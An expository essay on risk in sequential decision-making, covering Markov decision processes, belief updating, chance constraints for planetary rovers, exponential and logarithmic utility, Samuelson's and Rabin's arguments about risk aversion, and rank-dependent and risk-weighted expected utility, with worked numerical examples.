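# Risk limits in sequential decisions: how they are defined, set and updated

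## Deciding step by step when outcomes are uncertain

In a sequential decision problem, an agent (a person, an organisation or a machine) acts several times, chance affects the result of each action, and earlier results change what the agent can do later. Examples include a doctor adjusting a treatment over several months and a spacecraft operating with limited fuel. Risk needs special care in these problems because small chances of disaster accumulate. Someone who takes a 1% chance of ruin every day has less than a 3% chance of avoiding ruin for a year.

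An agent can deal with uncertain outcomes in two broad ways. It can count risk against an option when it values outcomes, or it can accept a limit on the probability of failure and look for the best plan within that limit. Both approaches use the same basic model of decisions.

### States, actions and policies

The standard model is the Markov decision process. *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) defines it with four parts: the states the world can be in, the actions the agent can take, the probability of each next state given the present state and action, and the reward for taking each action in each state. The model also assumes the Markov property, which means that once you know the present state and the action, the earlier history doesn't help you predict the next state.

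For example, suppose a planetary rover has two working hours left and takes one action per hour. The two states are a full battery and a low battery. Drilling on a full battery earns 10 points of scientific value, and the battery then stays full with probability 0.6 or becomes low with probability 0.4. Drilling on a low battery earns nothing and leaves it low. Photographing earns 4 points and leaves the battery as it was. Recharging earns nothing and fills the battery.

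This problem can be drawn as a decision tree, with a fork for each choice followed by a fork for each chance event. We solve it by working backward from the last hour, when the rover should drill if the battery is full (10 points) and photograph if it is low (4 points). We then use those values to evaluate the first hour. Drilling on a full battery earns 10 points in the first hour and an average of 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 4 in the last hour, for a total of 17.6. This total is an expected value, the average of the possible totals (20 and 14) weighted by their probabilities. An agent that ranks options only by expected value is risk-neutral.

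| Battery | Hours left | Drill | Photograph | Recharge |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full | 1 | 10 | 4 | 0 |
| Low | 1 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Full | 2 | 17.6 | 14 | 10 |
| Low | 2 | 4 | 8 | 10 |

Each entry assumes that the rover acts as well as possible afterwards.

The solution is a policy, a rule that specifies which action to take after every possible history of observations. Here the policy is to drill, then drill again if the battery is still full or photograph if it is low. The best fixed list of actions is to drill twice regardless of the battery, which has an expected value of 16 because the second attempt stalls 40% of the time. The policy's expected value is 1.6 points higher because the rover checks its battery before choosing its second action.

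*Planning under Continuous Time and Resource Uncertainty* (2013) cites an estimate that the rover on the 1997 Mars Pathfinder mission was idle for 40% to 75% of its time because plans failed. Rovers typically receive new commands about once a day, so if something unexpected happens and the plan has no branch for it, the rover can lose much of that day.

The horizon is the number of steps, or the length of time, over which outcomes and failures count. The low-battery rows of the table show why it matters. A rover with a low battery should recharge if two hours are left but take a photograph if only one is left, since a full battery is worth nothing once the mission is over. Kaelbling and colleagues make the general point that an agent with little time left should usually choose differently from one with a long time left.

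For problems with no fixed end, modellers often discount later rewards by a factor γ per step. This is mathematically the same as assuming the run has a probability 1 − γ of stopping after each step, so a discount factor of 0.99 is equivalent to a 1% chance of stopping after each step.

### When the agent cannot see the state

The rover above can read its own battery level, but an agent often gets only partial evidence about its state, such as a noisy sensor reading or a view that looks the same from several places. A Markov decision process with this limitation is called partially observable. The agent then bases its decisions on a belief state, which is the probability it assigns to each possible state given what it has observed.

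Kaelbling and colleagues illustrate this with an agent facing two closed doors, one with a tiger behind it and the other with a reward. The agent scores 10 for opening the door with the reward, −100 for opening the door with the tiger, and −1 each time it listens. Listening locates the tiger correctly 85% of the time.

Suppose the agent starts at 50–50 and hears the tiger on the left. It updates its probabilities with Bayes' rule, multiplying the old probability of each state by the chance of this observation in that state, then rescaling the results so that they sum to one.

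P(left | heard left) = (0.85 × 0.5) / (0.85 × 0.5 + 0.15 × 0.5) = 0.85

Opening the right-hand door now has an expected value of 0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 100 = −6.5, so the agent does better to listen again, which has a reward of −1. If it hears the tiger on the left a second time, the same belief update raises the probability that the tiger is there from 0.85 to about 0.97, and opening the right-hand door is then worth about +6.7. If it hears the tiger on the right instead, the probability returns to 0.5.

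Over a long run, the best policy in this problem is to keep listening until the agent has heard two more sounds from one side than from the other. If its hearing is only 65% accurate, the agent should wait for a difference of five.

Listening leaves the tiger where it is. When actions do change the state, the update needs a prediction before the correction: the agent first works out where its action has probably taken it, and then applies Bayes' rule to what it observes. In symbols, with b for the old belief, b′ for the new one, a for the action and o for the observation:

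b′(s′) = P(o | s′, a) × Σₛ P(s′ | s, a) b(s) / P(o | a, b)

The sum is the prediction, the factor in front of it is the correction, and the denominator does the rescaling.

A correctly computed belief state is a sufficient statistic, meaning that the full history of actions and observations adds no useful information beyond it. The agent can therefore treat its belief as the state and solve an ordinary Markov decision process over beliefs. *Belief-State Engine* (2026) notes that solving this problem exactly is PSPACE-hard when the horizon is finite (at least as hard as any problem that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory), and that no general algorithm exists when the horizon is infinite. Practical systems therefore use approximate solutions.

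The probability of failure that a risk limit constrains depends on the decision-maker's belief state as well as on the world, so it changes when new evidence arrives. In the tiger example, the chance of meeting the tiger behind the right-hand door fell from 50% to 15% to 3%, even though the tiger stayed where it was.

### Three things called risk

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007) lists five common technical meanings of "risk". In many disciplines, the standard meaning is expected harm, an expected value calculated by multiplying the probability of a bad event by its severity. For sequential decisions, it also helps to distinguish the spread of outcomes, the probability of a specified failure, and the agent's attitude to either.

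Spread is how far results scatter around their average. A coin flip that pays 40 or 60 and one that pays 0 or 100 both average 50, but their standard deviations are 10 and 50. Economists have used standard deviation as a measure of risk since the portfolio theory of the 1950s. In 1970, Michael Rothschild and Joseph Stiglitz defined a gamble as riskier when probability moves from the middle of the distribution to its tails while the average stays the same. Under both definitions, an unexpected windfall adds to risk just as a loss does.

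The probability of failure, by contrast, is undefined until someone specifies what counts as failure. If failure means ending up with less than 45, both coin flips fail half the time, although one has five times the spread of the other. If the threshold is 30 instead, the first flip never fails, while the second still fails half the time.

A strategy's average cost can be within budget even when the strategy has a substantial chance of exceeding it. Kim and Jang (2026), in *Chance-constrained selection of sequential intervention strategies from counterfactual estimates*, study sequences of treatments or repairs under a total budget. In one set of strategies that would all have passed a check on average cost, several had more than a fifth of their cost distribution above the budget.

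Attitude is a property of the agent, whereas spread and failure probability describe the option. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy has the example of a ticket with a 50% chance of €100, which someone considers to be worth €30. The average payout is €50, so this person gives up €20 of expected value to avoid the gamble and is risk-averse. A risk-neutral person would value the ticket at €50, and a risk-seeking one would value it at more. (Utility functions, which describe how much each extra euro is worth to someone, are the usual way to model this.)

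Caution of this kind is different from pessimism. A pessimist overestimates the chance of losing, while a cautious person may estimate it correctly and still prefer the smaller sure amount. Both turn down the ticket, but better evidence should change the pessimist's choice and need not change the cautious person's.

### Known and estimated probabilities

All the calculations so far assumed the probabilities were known. Decision theorists speak of decisions "under risk" when the probabilities are known and "under uncertainty" when they are missing or only partly known. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that, strictly, almost every real decision is made under uncertainty, and that treating the probabilities as known is a simplification. This is safer for a component with a long service record than for a new design whose failure rate comes from expert judgement.

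Two estimates can be equal even though one is much more reliable. Suppose engineers test one part 100 times and see one failure, and test another 10,000 times and see 100 failures. Both estimated failure rates are 1%. But a part with a true failure rate of 3% would have about a one-in-five chance of failing at most once in 100 tests, and practically no chance of failing 100 times or fewer in 10,000.

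Kim and Jang note that uncertainty about the model shrinks as observations accumulate, but the spread of the costs remains even for someone who knows the model exactly. For example, flipping a coin another thousand times helps you judge whether it is fair, but the next flip is still random.

In the tiger problem, the agent updates its belief about where the tiger is as it hears more sounds, but it assumes throughout that its hearing is 85% accurate. If the true figure is 65%, two sounds from behind the same door justify a belief of about 0.78 that the tiger is there, instead of 0.97, and opening the other door is no longer worth the risk.

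### Risk in the objective and risk in a constraint

A decision problem has an objective, which the agent tries to maximize, and may have constraints, which rule out some policies regardless of how well they meet the objective. Risk can be part of the objective or the constraints.

When risk is part of the objective, it changes how the agent values outcomes. The objective might subtract a penalty for each failure, give extra weight to the worst results, or value large gains less than proportionally. When risk is a constraint, the objective stays the same and the agent picks the best policy among those that meet the constraint. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2025) describes the constrained version as the prevalent one in recent work on safe reinforcement learning, where systems learn a policy by trial and error. In its basic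 form, the agent maximises the expected total reward while keeping the expected total of some cost at or below a set level.

Space missions tend to state their requirements as limits on probability, called chance constraints. *Chance-Constrained Dynamic Programming with Application to Risk-Aware Robotic Space Exploration* (Ono, Pavone and colleagues, 2014) reports that operators of the Mars rovers Spirit and Opportunity decided whether to correct the spacecraft's course before atmospheric entry by checking the probability of a safe landing against a fixed minimum, which was 91% for Spirit and 96% for Opportunity. *Verifiable Mission Planning For Space Operations* (Rommel, Hibbard and colleagues, 2025) uses the same kind of constraint for GRACE-FO, a pair of satellites that measure Earth's gravity, one of which has a failed accelerometer. The planner maximizes expected reward while keeping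 the probability that the spacecraft never enters an unsafe state at or above a set minimum.

Penalizing failure and limiting its probability can lead to different decisions. Suppose option A has an expected gain of 10 and a 5% chance of failure, and option B has an expected gain of 8 and a 1% chance. With a penalty of 60 per failure, A is worth 7 and B is worth 7.4, so the agent picks B. The agent also picks B if the chance of failure is instead limited to 2%. If the expected gain from A rises to 100, the agent switches to A under the penalty, since A is now worth 97, but must still pick B under the limit.

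The limit also has a flaw, because it doesn't reward safety beyond what it requires. Options with a 1.9% and a 0.1% chance of failure both meet it, so the agent will take the riskier one for any extra gain, however small.

Ono and colleagues object that the size of a penalty is arbitrary, and that the people responsible for a mission usually want an explicit bound on the probability of failure. The objection is fair, but penalties and explicit bounds are more closely related than it suggests. For many constrained problems, some penalty makes an unconstrained agent behave as the constrained one would, though sometimes only if the agent may randomise between policies. Kushwaha and colleagues describe this penalty as the price of violating the constraint.

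*Reward Constrained Policy Optimization* (2018) applies the idea to a simulated Mars rover whose shorter path runs past more rocks. The task is to find the crash penalty that brings the probability of failure under a given threshold. In practice, an operator can fix the penalty and let the probability of failure vary with the gains on offer, or fix the limit on that probability and let the implied penalty vary.

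### A rover with ten crossings

An example with a second rover combines these ideas. The rover must cross rough ground ten times, choosing a short or a long route before each crossing. It collects its gain after each crossing it completes. If it is lost during a crossing, it keeps what it has already collected and earns nothing more.

The horizon is the ten crossings, and the failure event is the loss of the rover during any of them. The operator sets the threshold, the largest allowed probability of failure, at 5% for the whole mission. A threshold means little without a stated failure event and horizon. For now, we assume that the probabilities are known and that the danger on each crossing does not depend on how the earlier ones went.

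| Route | Gain per completed crossing | Chance of loss per crossing | Chance of loss if the rover takes this route all ten times |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Short | 10 | 1% | 9.6% |
| Long | 8 | 0.1% | 1.0% |

The last column is one minus the chance of surviving every crossing. On the short route, the chance of surviving all ten is 0.99 to the tenth power, or about 0.904, which leaves a 9.6% chance of loss. Adding up ten chances of 1% would give 10%, which is slightly too high because a rover can be lost only once. On the long route, the chance of survival is 0.999 to the tenth power, or about 0.990, which leaves a 1.0% chance of loss. Ten short crossings therefore exceed the operator's limit, while ten long ones use about a fifth of it.

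## Risk aversion as diminishing value of gains

One way to build caution into an agent's objective is to give each extra unit of gain less value than the one before. Daniel Bernoulli suggested this in 1738 to explain why nobody would pay an unlimited price for a coin game with an infinite expected payout.

### Expected utility and the certainty equivalent

A utility function u assigns a value u(w) to having wealth w, where wealth can be money or any other resource. An agent that maximises expected utility picks the option with the highest expected value of u, instead of the highest expected wealth. If the graph of u flattens as wealth rises, the agent is risk-averse, because a loss lowers its utility more than an equal gain would raise it.

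Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) uses the utility function u(w) = 1 − exp(−0.01w), with w in dollars. Suppose an agent with this function and no other wealth can choose between $40 for sure and a 50% chance of $100. The utility of $100 is 1 − exp(−1), or about 0.632, so the gamble has an expected utility of about 0.316. The utility of $40 is about 0.330. The agent therefore takes the $40, even though the gamble pays $50 on average.

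The certainty equivalent of a gamble is the sure amount that the agent values as much as the gamble. Solving 1 − exp(−0.01c) = 0.316 for the certainty equivalent c gives about $38. The risk premium is the average payout minus the certainty equivalent, or about $12 here.

How large the premium is depends on how sharply the utility function bends. The usual measure of this is the Arrow-Pratt coefficient of absolute risk aversion, named after the economists Kenneth Arrow and John Pratt:

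A(w) = −u″(w) / u′(w)

The numerator is how fast the value of an extra dollar falls as wealth rises, and the denominator is the value of an extra dollar now. Dividing keeps the measure the same when every utility is doubled, as it should be, since doubling changes none of the agent's choices. Pratt (1964), in *Risk Aversion in the Small and in the Large*, showed that the risk premium for a small gamble is roughly half the coefficient times the gamble's variance. The half chance of $100 has a variance of 2,500, so the rule gives a premium of ½ × 0.01 × 2,500 = $12.50, close to the exact $12.

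### Fixed caution and caution that falls with wealth

The utility function u(w) = 1 − exp(−αw) has an absolute risk aversion coefficient of α at every level of wealth. Economists call this constant absolute risk aversion, or CARA. The main alternative is constant relative risk aversion, or CRRA, where wealth times the absolute coefficient is a constant ρ. The CRRA utility functions are w^(1−ρ)/(1−ρ) when ρ is not 1 and the logarithm of w when ρ is 1. A CRRA agent's absolute coefficient is ρ/w, so the agent becomes less cautious about a bet of a given size as it gets richer.

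The table gives the certainty equivalent of the same half chance of $100 for two agents at different levels of wealth.

| Wealth before the bet | CARA agent, α = 0.01 | Agent with logarithmic utility |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $50 | $38.0 | $36.6 |
| $100 | $38.0 | $41.4 |
| $1,000 | $38.0 | $48.8 |
| $10,000 | $38.0 | $49.9 |

The CARA agent prefers $40 to the gamble whatever its wealth, while the logarithmic agent prefers the $40 only if its wealth is below $80. If a bet grows in proportion to the logarithmic agent's wealth, the agent values it at a constant share of that wealth. For example, a half chance of doubling its money is worth 41.4% of its wealth whether it has $100 or $1 million.

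Caution that falls as wealth grows fits ordinary experience better, but it makes an agent harder to predict, because an observer has to know what the agent counts as its wealth. Meyer and Meyer show that including or excluding a component of wealth can change measured relative risk aversion by an order of magnitude. For example, someone with $1,000 in the bank, a house worth $99,000 and a coefficient of absolute risk aversion of 0.001 has a relative risk aversion of 1 if only the bank balance counts and 100 if the house counts too.

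### The entropic risk measure

The calculation that gave $38 works for any gamble X under exponential utility. Setting the utility of c equal to the expected utility of X gives exp(−αc) = E[exp(−αX)], where E stands for the average over outcomes. Taking logarithms gives the certainty equivalent:

c = −(1/α) ln E[exp(−αX)]

For costs the signs flip. The result is the entropic risk measure, which turns a distribution over a cost C into a single number:

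ρ(C) = (1/α) ln E[exp(αC)]

With α at 0.01, a 50% chance of a $100 cost counts as a sure cost of $62. With α at 0.001, it counts as $51, close to the average of $50. With α at 0.1, it counts as $93, close to the worst case of $100. For small α, the measure is approximately the average cost plus α/2 times the variance. A negative α describes a risk-seeking agent.

Adding a sure $10 to every outcome raises the entropic measure by exactly $10. This property makes exponential utility unusually convenient for sequential decisions.

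### Working backward with exponential utility

In *Risk-Sensitive Markov Decision Processes* (1972), Howard and Matheson combined exponential utility with the Markov decision process. They assumed that adding a fixed amount to every prize in a gamble adds the same amount to its certainty equivalent. They noted that only linear and exponential utility functions have this property.

An agent with exponential utility wants exp(−α × total reward) to be as small as possible on average. Since the total is a sum, its exponential is a product with one factor per step. Let Vₙ(s) be the lowest average the agent can achieve from state s with n steps left, counting only future rewards, and let V₀ be 1. Then

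Vₙ(s) = min over a of Σ P(s′ | s, a) exp(−α r(s, a, s′)) Vₙ₋₁(s′)

where the sum runs over the possible next states s′ and r is the reward. A risk-neutral agent works backward in the same way but adds each reward to the value of what follows. Here the agent multiplies. At the end, −(1/α) ln Vₙ(s) converts the answer back into a certainty equivalent.

In the example of the rover with ten crossings, let α be 0.05 per point of gain. For the last crossing, the short route gives 0.01 + 0.99 × exp(−0.5) = 0.610 and the long route gives 0.001 + 0.999 × exp(−0.4) = 0.671. Lower values are better, so the rover takes the short route. Working backward, the short route is best for the last five crossings and the long route for the first five, when losing the rover would forfeit more future gains. A risk-neutral rover would take the short route all ten times. The cautious plan still has a 5.4% chance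 of losing the rover, which exceeds the operator's 5% limit. A different α would give a different figure, but the utility function does not link α to the limit.

The rover's choice at each crossing depends on how many crossings remain and not on how many points it has collected. If it has already gained G, its expected disutility is

E[exp(−α(G + X))] = exp(−αG) × E[exp(−αX)]

for every possible future X. The factor exp(−αG) is the same for every option, so it cannot affect which one is best.

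Independent background risk, meaning uncertainty about the agent's other holdings that is unrelated to the present choice, drops out for the same reason. If B is the uncertain amount from elsewhere, E[exp(−α(B + X))] equals E[exp(−αB)] × E[exp(−αX)], and the first factor is again common to all options. The comparison fails if extreme losses from elsewhere are so likely that this factor is infinite. Forethought points out that only CARA and risk-neutral agents ignore background risk in this way, which is one reason it recommends CARA as a target for training AI systems.

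How much a gamble is worth to a CARA agent depends on whether it is independent of the gambles the agent already holds. Suppose an agent with α at 0.01 holds one ticket with a half chance of $100. A second, independent ticket with the same odds and prize is worth $38 to it. But a second ticket that pays $100 exactly when the first one doesn't pay is worth $62, because the two together guarantee $100.

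*Distributional Deep Hedging* (2026) uses the property to plan trades that offset the risk of a financial position. The value of the position is the profit or loss so far plus a function of the current market and holdings, so the planner can ignore past profits when it chooses the next trade. With most other utility functions, the planner has to keep track of the running total. The general method, given in *More Risk-Sensitive Markov Decision Processes*, is to enlarge the state and solve an ordinary Markov decision process. A rover with logarithmic utility, for example, would need a separate plan for each number of points it might have collected.

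Discounting removes some of this simplicity. *Approximate Solution of Infinite-horizon Risk-sensitive Markov Decision Processes* (Zhang, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) describes how each step multiplies the risk parameter α by the discount factor. An agent that starts with α at 0.05 and discounts by 0.9 per step has an effective α of about 0.017 after ten steps. It may therefore act differently in the same state later, even though its environment works the same way. Without discounting, α stays constant, and exponential utility is also time-consistent.

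### Does repetition make caution irrational?

By the recursion, a CARA agent with α at 0.01 values a hundred independent gambles, each with a half chance of paying $100, at 100 × $38 = $3,800, although they pay $5,000 on average and the total will probably be near that. Many people find this strange. They accept caution about a single gamble, but they expect luck to even out over a long series and think a sensible agent should then care only about the average.

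Paul Samuelson once offered some lunch colleagues a bet on a coin toss, in which they would win $200 or lose $100. One colleague refused because he would feel the loss more than the gain, but he said he would accept 100 such bets. His instinct is easy to understand, because the 100 bets pay $5,000 on average and the chance of ending up behind is about 1 in 2,300. Samuelson argued against this reasoning in his 1963 article *Risk and Uncertainty*.

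Samuelson argued that the colleague's two answers could not both be right, given these premises:

1. He maximises expected utility.
2. The tosses are independent, and he commits in advance to the whole series.
3. He would refuse a single bet at every level of wealth that the series might bring him to.

Suppose someone would refuse a single bet on a coin toss whatever his wealth, and is offered 100 such bets. After 99 tosses he would rather skip the last, so 100 bets are worse for him than 99. By the same reasoning, 99 are worse than 98, and so on down to none. He should therefore refuse any number of these bets.

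The law of large numbers does not justify the colleague's position. Ross (1999) explains in *Adding Risks* that the law concerns averages, while the colleague's wealth depends on the sum. Going from one toss to 100 reduces the standard deviation of the average result from $150 to $15, but raises that of the total from $150 to $1,500.

A CARA agent meets Samuelson's conditions exactly when it refuses the single bet. With α at 0.01, one bet is as bad as losing $36 for sure, and 100 bets are as bad as losing about $3,550. Samuelson suggested that his colleague really wanted to divide the risk by taking 100 bets of $2 against $1. The same agent values that series at $49, close to its average gain of $50.

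The colleague could drop expected utility and choose whichever option is more likely to leave him better off. Samuelson replied that under this rule he would accept a 51% chance of winning a million dollars against a 49% chance of losing a million. The rule can also give him circular preferences, so that he prefers X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X.

Samuelson's argument is weakest where it assumes that he would refuse the bet at every level of wealth. He warned in a footnote that a long series might be worth taking if single bets become acceptable at higher wealth and losses at lower wealth are not infinitely bad. Ross goes further and argues that accepting a long series of individually unacceptable bets is consistent with expected utility and "quite usual".

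For example, suppose each dollar below the colleague's starting wealth counts 2.5 times as much as each dollar above it. One toss then scores ½ × 200 − ½ × 2.5 × 100 = −25, so he refuses it. Two tosses have a quarter chance of +$400, a half chance of +$100 and a quarter chance of −$200, which scores 100 + 50 − 125 = +25. He accepts the pair because, if he wins the first toss, losing the second still leaves him above his starting wealth.

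Whether repeating a bet makes an agent less cautious depends on its utility function. Under exponential utility, repetition has no effect. Under power and logarithmic utility, caution falls as wealth grows, but *Proper Risk Aversion* (1987) proves that for all three functions, an undesirable bet never becomes desirable when another independent undesirable bet is added. An agent with any of these functions that refuses the first toss at its present wealth should therefore refuse the whole series, since each further toss adds another such bet.

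An agent with logarithmic utility may accept a good bet once but refuse to commit to a series of them. With $5,000, it would take Samuelson's bet once, since it accepts that bet at any wealth above $200. But it wouldn't commit to 100 of them, because enough losses would wipe it out, and logarithmic utility falls without limit as wealth approaches zero.

The long run has also been used to argue for a particular degree of caution, that of maximising the expected logarithm of wealth. If an agent bets a share of its wealth each time, its results multiply, and given enough rounds this strategy is almost certain to finish ahead of a different fixed strategy. Samuelson (1971), in *The "Fallacy" of Maximizing the Geometric Mean in Long Sequences*, objected that being almost certain to finish ahead is different from maximising expected utility.

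When betting at even odds on a coin that lands heads 60% of the time, an agent with logarithmic utility stakes 20% of its wealth on heads each round. After ten rounds, its wealth has grown by a factor of 1.48 on average. A risk-neutral agent stakes everything each round. It has a 0.6% chance of winning all ten rounds and ending with 1,024 times its original wealth, and otherwise it goes broke, so its average is a factor of 6.2. Staking everything is the right strategy for an agent that really is risk-neutral, though most people would call it reckless. Its lead in expected wealth grows with more rounds.

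### Rabin's calibration theorem

Another objection comes from the economist Matthew Rabin, who proved in 2000 that, under expected utility, modest caution about small bets implies absurd caution about large ones.

Suppose someone refuses an even chance of losing $100 or gaining $110, and would refuse it at any level of wealth. Gaining $110 must then add no more utility than losing $100 would remove. Since the value of a dollar falls as wealth rises, an extra dollar at $110 above present wealth is worth at most 10/11 as much as one at $100 below it. So each time the person becomes $210 richer, an extra dollar loses at least an eleventh of its value.

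Each $210 gained cuts the value of an extra dollar to the person by at least 1/11, and these cuts compound. By the time the person is $10,000 richer, an extra dollar is worth only about 1% of what it is worth now. All future gains together, however large, are worth at most 210 × (1 + 10/11 + (10/11)² + …) = $2,310, measured by what a dollar is worth now. Losses become more painful at the same rate, so losing $1,680 outweighs any possible gain. The person must therefore refuse an even chance of losing $1,680 or gaining a billion dollars. Under Rabin's own, tighter bound, the person refuses an even chance of losing $1,000 or gaining any amount.

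A CARA agent's wealth doesn't affect whether it accepts a bet, so the theorem applies to it fully. A CARA agent that barely refuses the $100 bet has an α of about 0.0009 and won't risk losing $770 at even odds, however large the possible gain. The agent with an α of 0.01 is far more risk-averse and would take $70 for sure over a 50% chance of any sum, however large.

### Replies to the theorem

One can accept the theorem and give up caution about small bets. An agent with a sensible attitude to large stakes should be almost risk-neutral about small ones. Forethought gives the example of a CARA agent with α = 0.000001, which is roughly indifferent between $1,000 for sure and a 50% chance of $2,001. The same agent would take $700,000 for sure over a 50% chance of any larger prize. This is hard to fault as advice, but it doesn't describe people, who do turn down small favourable bets.

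Khaw, Li and Woodford, in *Cognitive Imprecision and Small-Stakes Risk Aversion*, attribute this behaviour to imprecise mental representations of the amounts and probabilities. The caution would then come from something like a perceptual error, which would also explain why people answer the same question differently on different occasions. If they are right, refusing the $100 bet is weak evidence of how much someone values money and is not a sound basis for extrapolating to large stakes.

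Others argue that people judge each bet on its own instead of as part of their total wealth, which is called narrow framing. Schechter (2006), in *Risk Aversion and Expected-Utility Theory*, describes a related reply by James Cox and Vjollca Sadiraj that Rabin's problem affects expected utility of wealth but not expected utility of income. For example, someone who weighs losses 2.5 times as heavily as gains, both measured relative to their current wealth, refuses the $100 bet at every level of wealth but accepts an even chance of losing $1,000 or gaining any amount above $2,500.

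Critics answer that valuing changes in wealth instead of final wealth already abandons standard expected utility. It also makes choices depend on whether bets are offered separately or together. The person in the coin-toss example accepts two bets offered together but refuses each one when it is offered separately, if they measure changes from their current wealth each time.

Another option is to replace expected utility with a theory such as rank-dependent utility, which gives outcomes extra weight according to their rank. But in *Calibration Results for Non‐Expected Utility Theories*, Safra and Segal (2008) show that arguments similar to Rabin's also apply to a broad range of alternatives to expected utility.

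In *Background Risk and Small-Stakes Risk Aversion*, Mu, Pomatto and colleagues (2024) show more generally that, under plausible levels of background risk, no theory of choice can combine caution about small gambles, attention to background risk, and respect for stochastic dominance. (One option stochastically dominates another if, for every amount, it gives at least as good a chance of exceeding that amount.) This is because enough independent variation in a person's other income can mask the small losses from a favourable gamble, so that taking the gamble dominates refusing it.

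Narrow framing avoids the conflict by ignoring background risk. An agent built from scratch seems to lose less by giving up caution about small gambles instead. An agent with logarithmic utility and $10,000 already has almost no such caution, since it would give up only 12 cents of average payout to avoid the uncertainty in a 50% chance of winning $100.

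## Giving extra weight to the worst outcomes

Under expected utility, an agent weights each outcome by its probability, so its caution can come only from the curvature of its utility function. An agent can also be cautious by giving the worst outcomes more weight than their probabilities.

### The Allais choices

In 1953 the French economist Maurice Allais published a pair of choices in which many people violate expected utility. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) uses a version in which a random draw picks one of 100 numbered tickets. You choose between A and B, and then, separately, between C and D.

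| Option | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–34 | Tickets 35–100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | $0 | $2,500 | $2,400 |
| B | $2,400 | $2,400 | $2,400 |
| C | $0 | $2,500 | $0 |
| D | $2,400 | $2,400 | $0 |

Many people choose B over A, because an extra $100 isn't worth a 1% chance of missing out on a sure $2,400. They also choose C over D, because they will probably win nothing either way and might as well try for the larger prize.

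No utility function can produce both choices. If B has the higher expected utility, subtracting the 66 tickets that A and B share leaves

0.34 u(2,400) > 0.33 u(2,500) + 0.01 u(0)

If C has a higher expected utility than D, subtracting their 66 shared tickets leaves the same inequality the other way round.

The two choices together break the independence axiom. Under this axiom, if you find one option at least as good as another, you should still find it at least as good after each is mixed with the same chance of the same third outcome. Here the third outcome is whatever tickets 35–100 pay. Leonard Savage's version, for agents who supply their own probabilities, is called the sure-thing principle.

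Describing the outcomes more fully can reconcile these choices with expected utility. Winning nothing after turning down a sure $2,400 may bring regret that winning nothing in the second choice does not, which would make the $0 in option A a worse outcome than the $0 in option C. This is a good explanation for someone who minds the regret. But if any difference between gambles can go into the description of an outcome, expected utility is compatible with every pattern of choice.

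### Weighting outcomes by rank

The obvious way to give bad outcomes extra weight is to transform each probability separately, as the economist Handa proposed in 1977, but this can make an agent choose an option that is certain to pay less. If an agent squares each probability, for example, an even chance of $100 or $101 scores 0.25 × 100 + 0.25 × 101 = $50.25, so the agent would rather have $99 for sure.

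Quiggin (2022), in *Production under uncertainty and choice under uncertainty*, recalls that he developed rank-dependent utility, published in 1982, while working out how to correct this model. He made an outcome's weight depend on its rank as well as its probability. The agent orders the outcomes from worst to best and transforms the cumulative probability, the chance of doing no better than a given outcome. Each outcome's weight is the increase in the transformed probability from the previous outcome to that one. The weights therefore add up to one, and an option that has a better outcome in every case always scores higher.

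Quiggin gave the example of a worker whose wage could be any amount from $20,000.01 to $21,000.00, and who also had a 1 in 100,000 chance of winning a job that paid $1 million. Each exact wage was about as likely as the $1 million job, but Quiggin thought it reasonable to give the extreme outcome a different weight from an ordinary one. Overweighting both the best and worst outcomes can explain why the same person buys insurance and lottery tickets.

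The philosopher Lara Buchak uses the same kind of weighting in her theory of risk-weighted expected utility, or REU. Buchak (2017), in *Precis of Risk and Rationality*, asks us to think of a gamble as a guaranteed minimum plus a series of possible improvements. With outcomes x₁ to xₙ ordered from worst to best, and pᵢ the probability of getting xᵢ or better,

REU = u(x₁) + r(p₂)[u(x₂) − u(x₁)] + … + r(pₙ)[u(xₙ) − u(xₙ₋₁)]

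The risk function r runs from r(0) = 0 to r(1) = 1 and never falls. If r(p) = p, the formula gives ordinary expected utility. If r is convex, meaning that it gets steeper as p rises, the formula weights an improvement by less than its probability, and Buchak calls the agent risk-avoidant.

An agent with r(p) = p² has a 50% chance of winning $100 and otherwise gets nothing. Its utility equals the amount of money, so none of its caution comes from u. The guaranteed minimum is $0, and the improvement of $100 has a weight of 0.5² = 0.25, so the gamble is worth $25 to this agent, compared with $50 to a risk-neutral one. In general, this agent values a gamble at the average of the worse of two independent draws from it. Here, both draws pay $100 a quarter of the time, so that average is also $25.

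Buchak's example is a choice between a dull, stable job with a utility of 4 and a start-up with four possible outcomes.

| Start-up's result | Utility | Probability | Probability of at least this |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fails | 1 | 20% | 100% |
| Moderate success | 4 | 50% | 80% |
| Great success | 6 | 29% | 30% |
| Amazing success | 7 | 1% | 1% |

The start-up has an expected utility of 4.01, so an expected-utility maximiser takes it. With r(p) = p², the start-up's value is 1 + 0.64 × 3 + 0.09 × 2 + 0.0001 × 1 = 3.10, and the agent keeps the stable job. With r(p) = √p, which gives extra weight to the better outcomes, the start-up's value is 4.88.

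A milder risk function, r(p) = p^1.25, produces the Allais choices with utility still equal to money. The agent chooses B (worth about $2,400) over A (about $2,395), and C (about $625) over D (about $623). Raising the chance of a prize from 99% to 100% adds more weight than raising it from 33% to 34%. If the curve is too steep, the agent no longer makes both choices. An agent that squares probabilities still chooses B over A, but it also chooses D over C.

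REU also allows caution about small bets without the consequences that Rabin derived. With r(p) = p² and utility equal to money, an agent refuses an even chance of losing $100 or gaining $110, but accepts an even chance of losing $1,000 or gaining any amount above $3,000. In *On Risk and Rationality*, Armendt treats Rabin's theorem as strong evidence that the shape of a utility function cannot fully explain plausible levels of risk aversion. However, the small-stakes caution is fragile because Mu and colleagues' result on background risk also applies to REU.

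The same agent would make the same choice as Samuelson's colleague, refusing a single toss but accepting 100. It values one toss, which wins $200 or loses $100, at −$25, two tosses at −$12.50, and three at about +$9. It values 100 tosses at about $4,155, provided it commits to the whole series and evaluates the total once, at the start.

### Buchak's case and the independence objection

Cumulative prospect theory, which Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published in 1992, uses rank-based weights to describe how people choose. Buchak makes a stronger claim for risk-weighted expected utility (REU), which she offers as a rival account of ideal rationality, as Briggs (2015) explains in a review of her book, *Risk and Rationality*.

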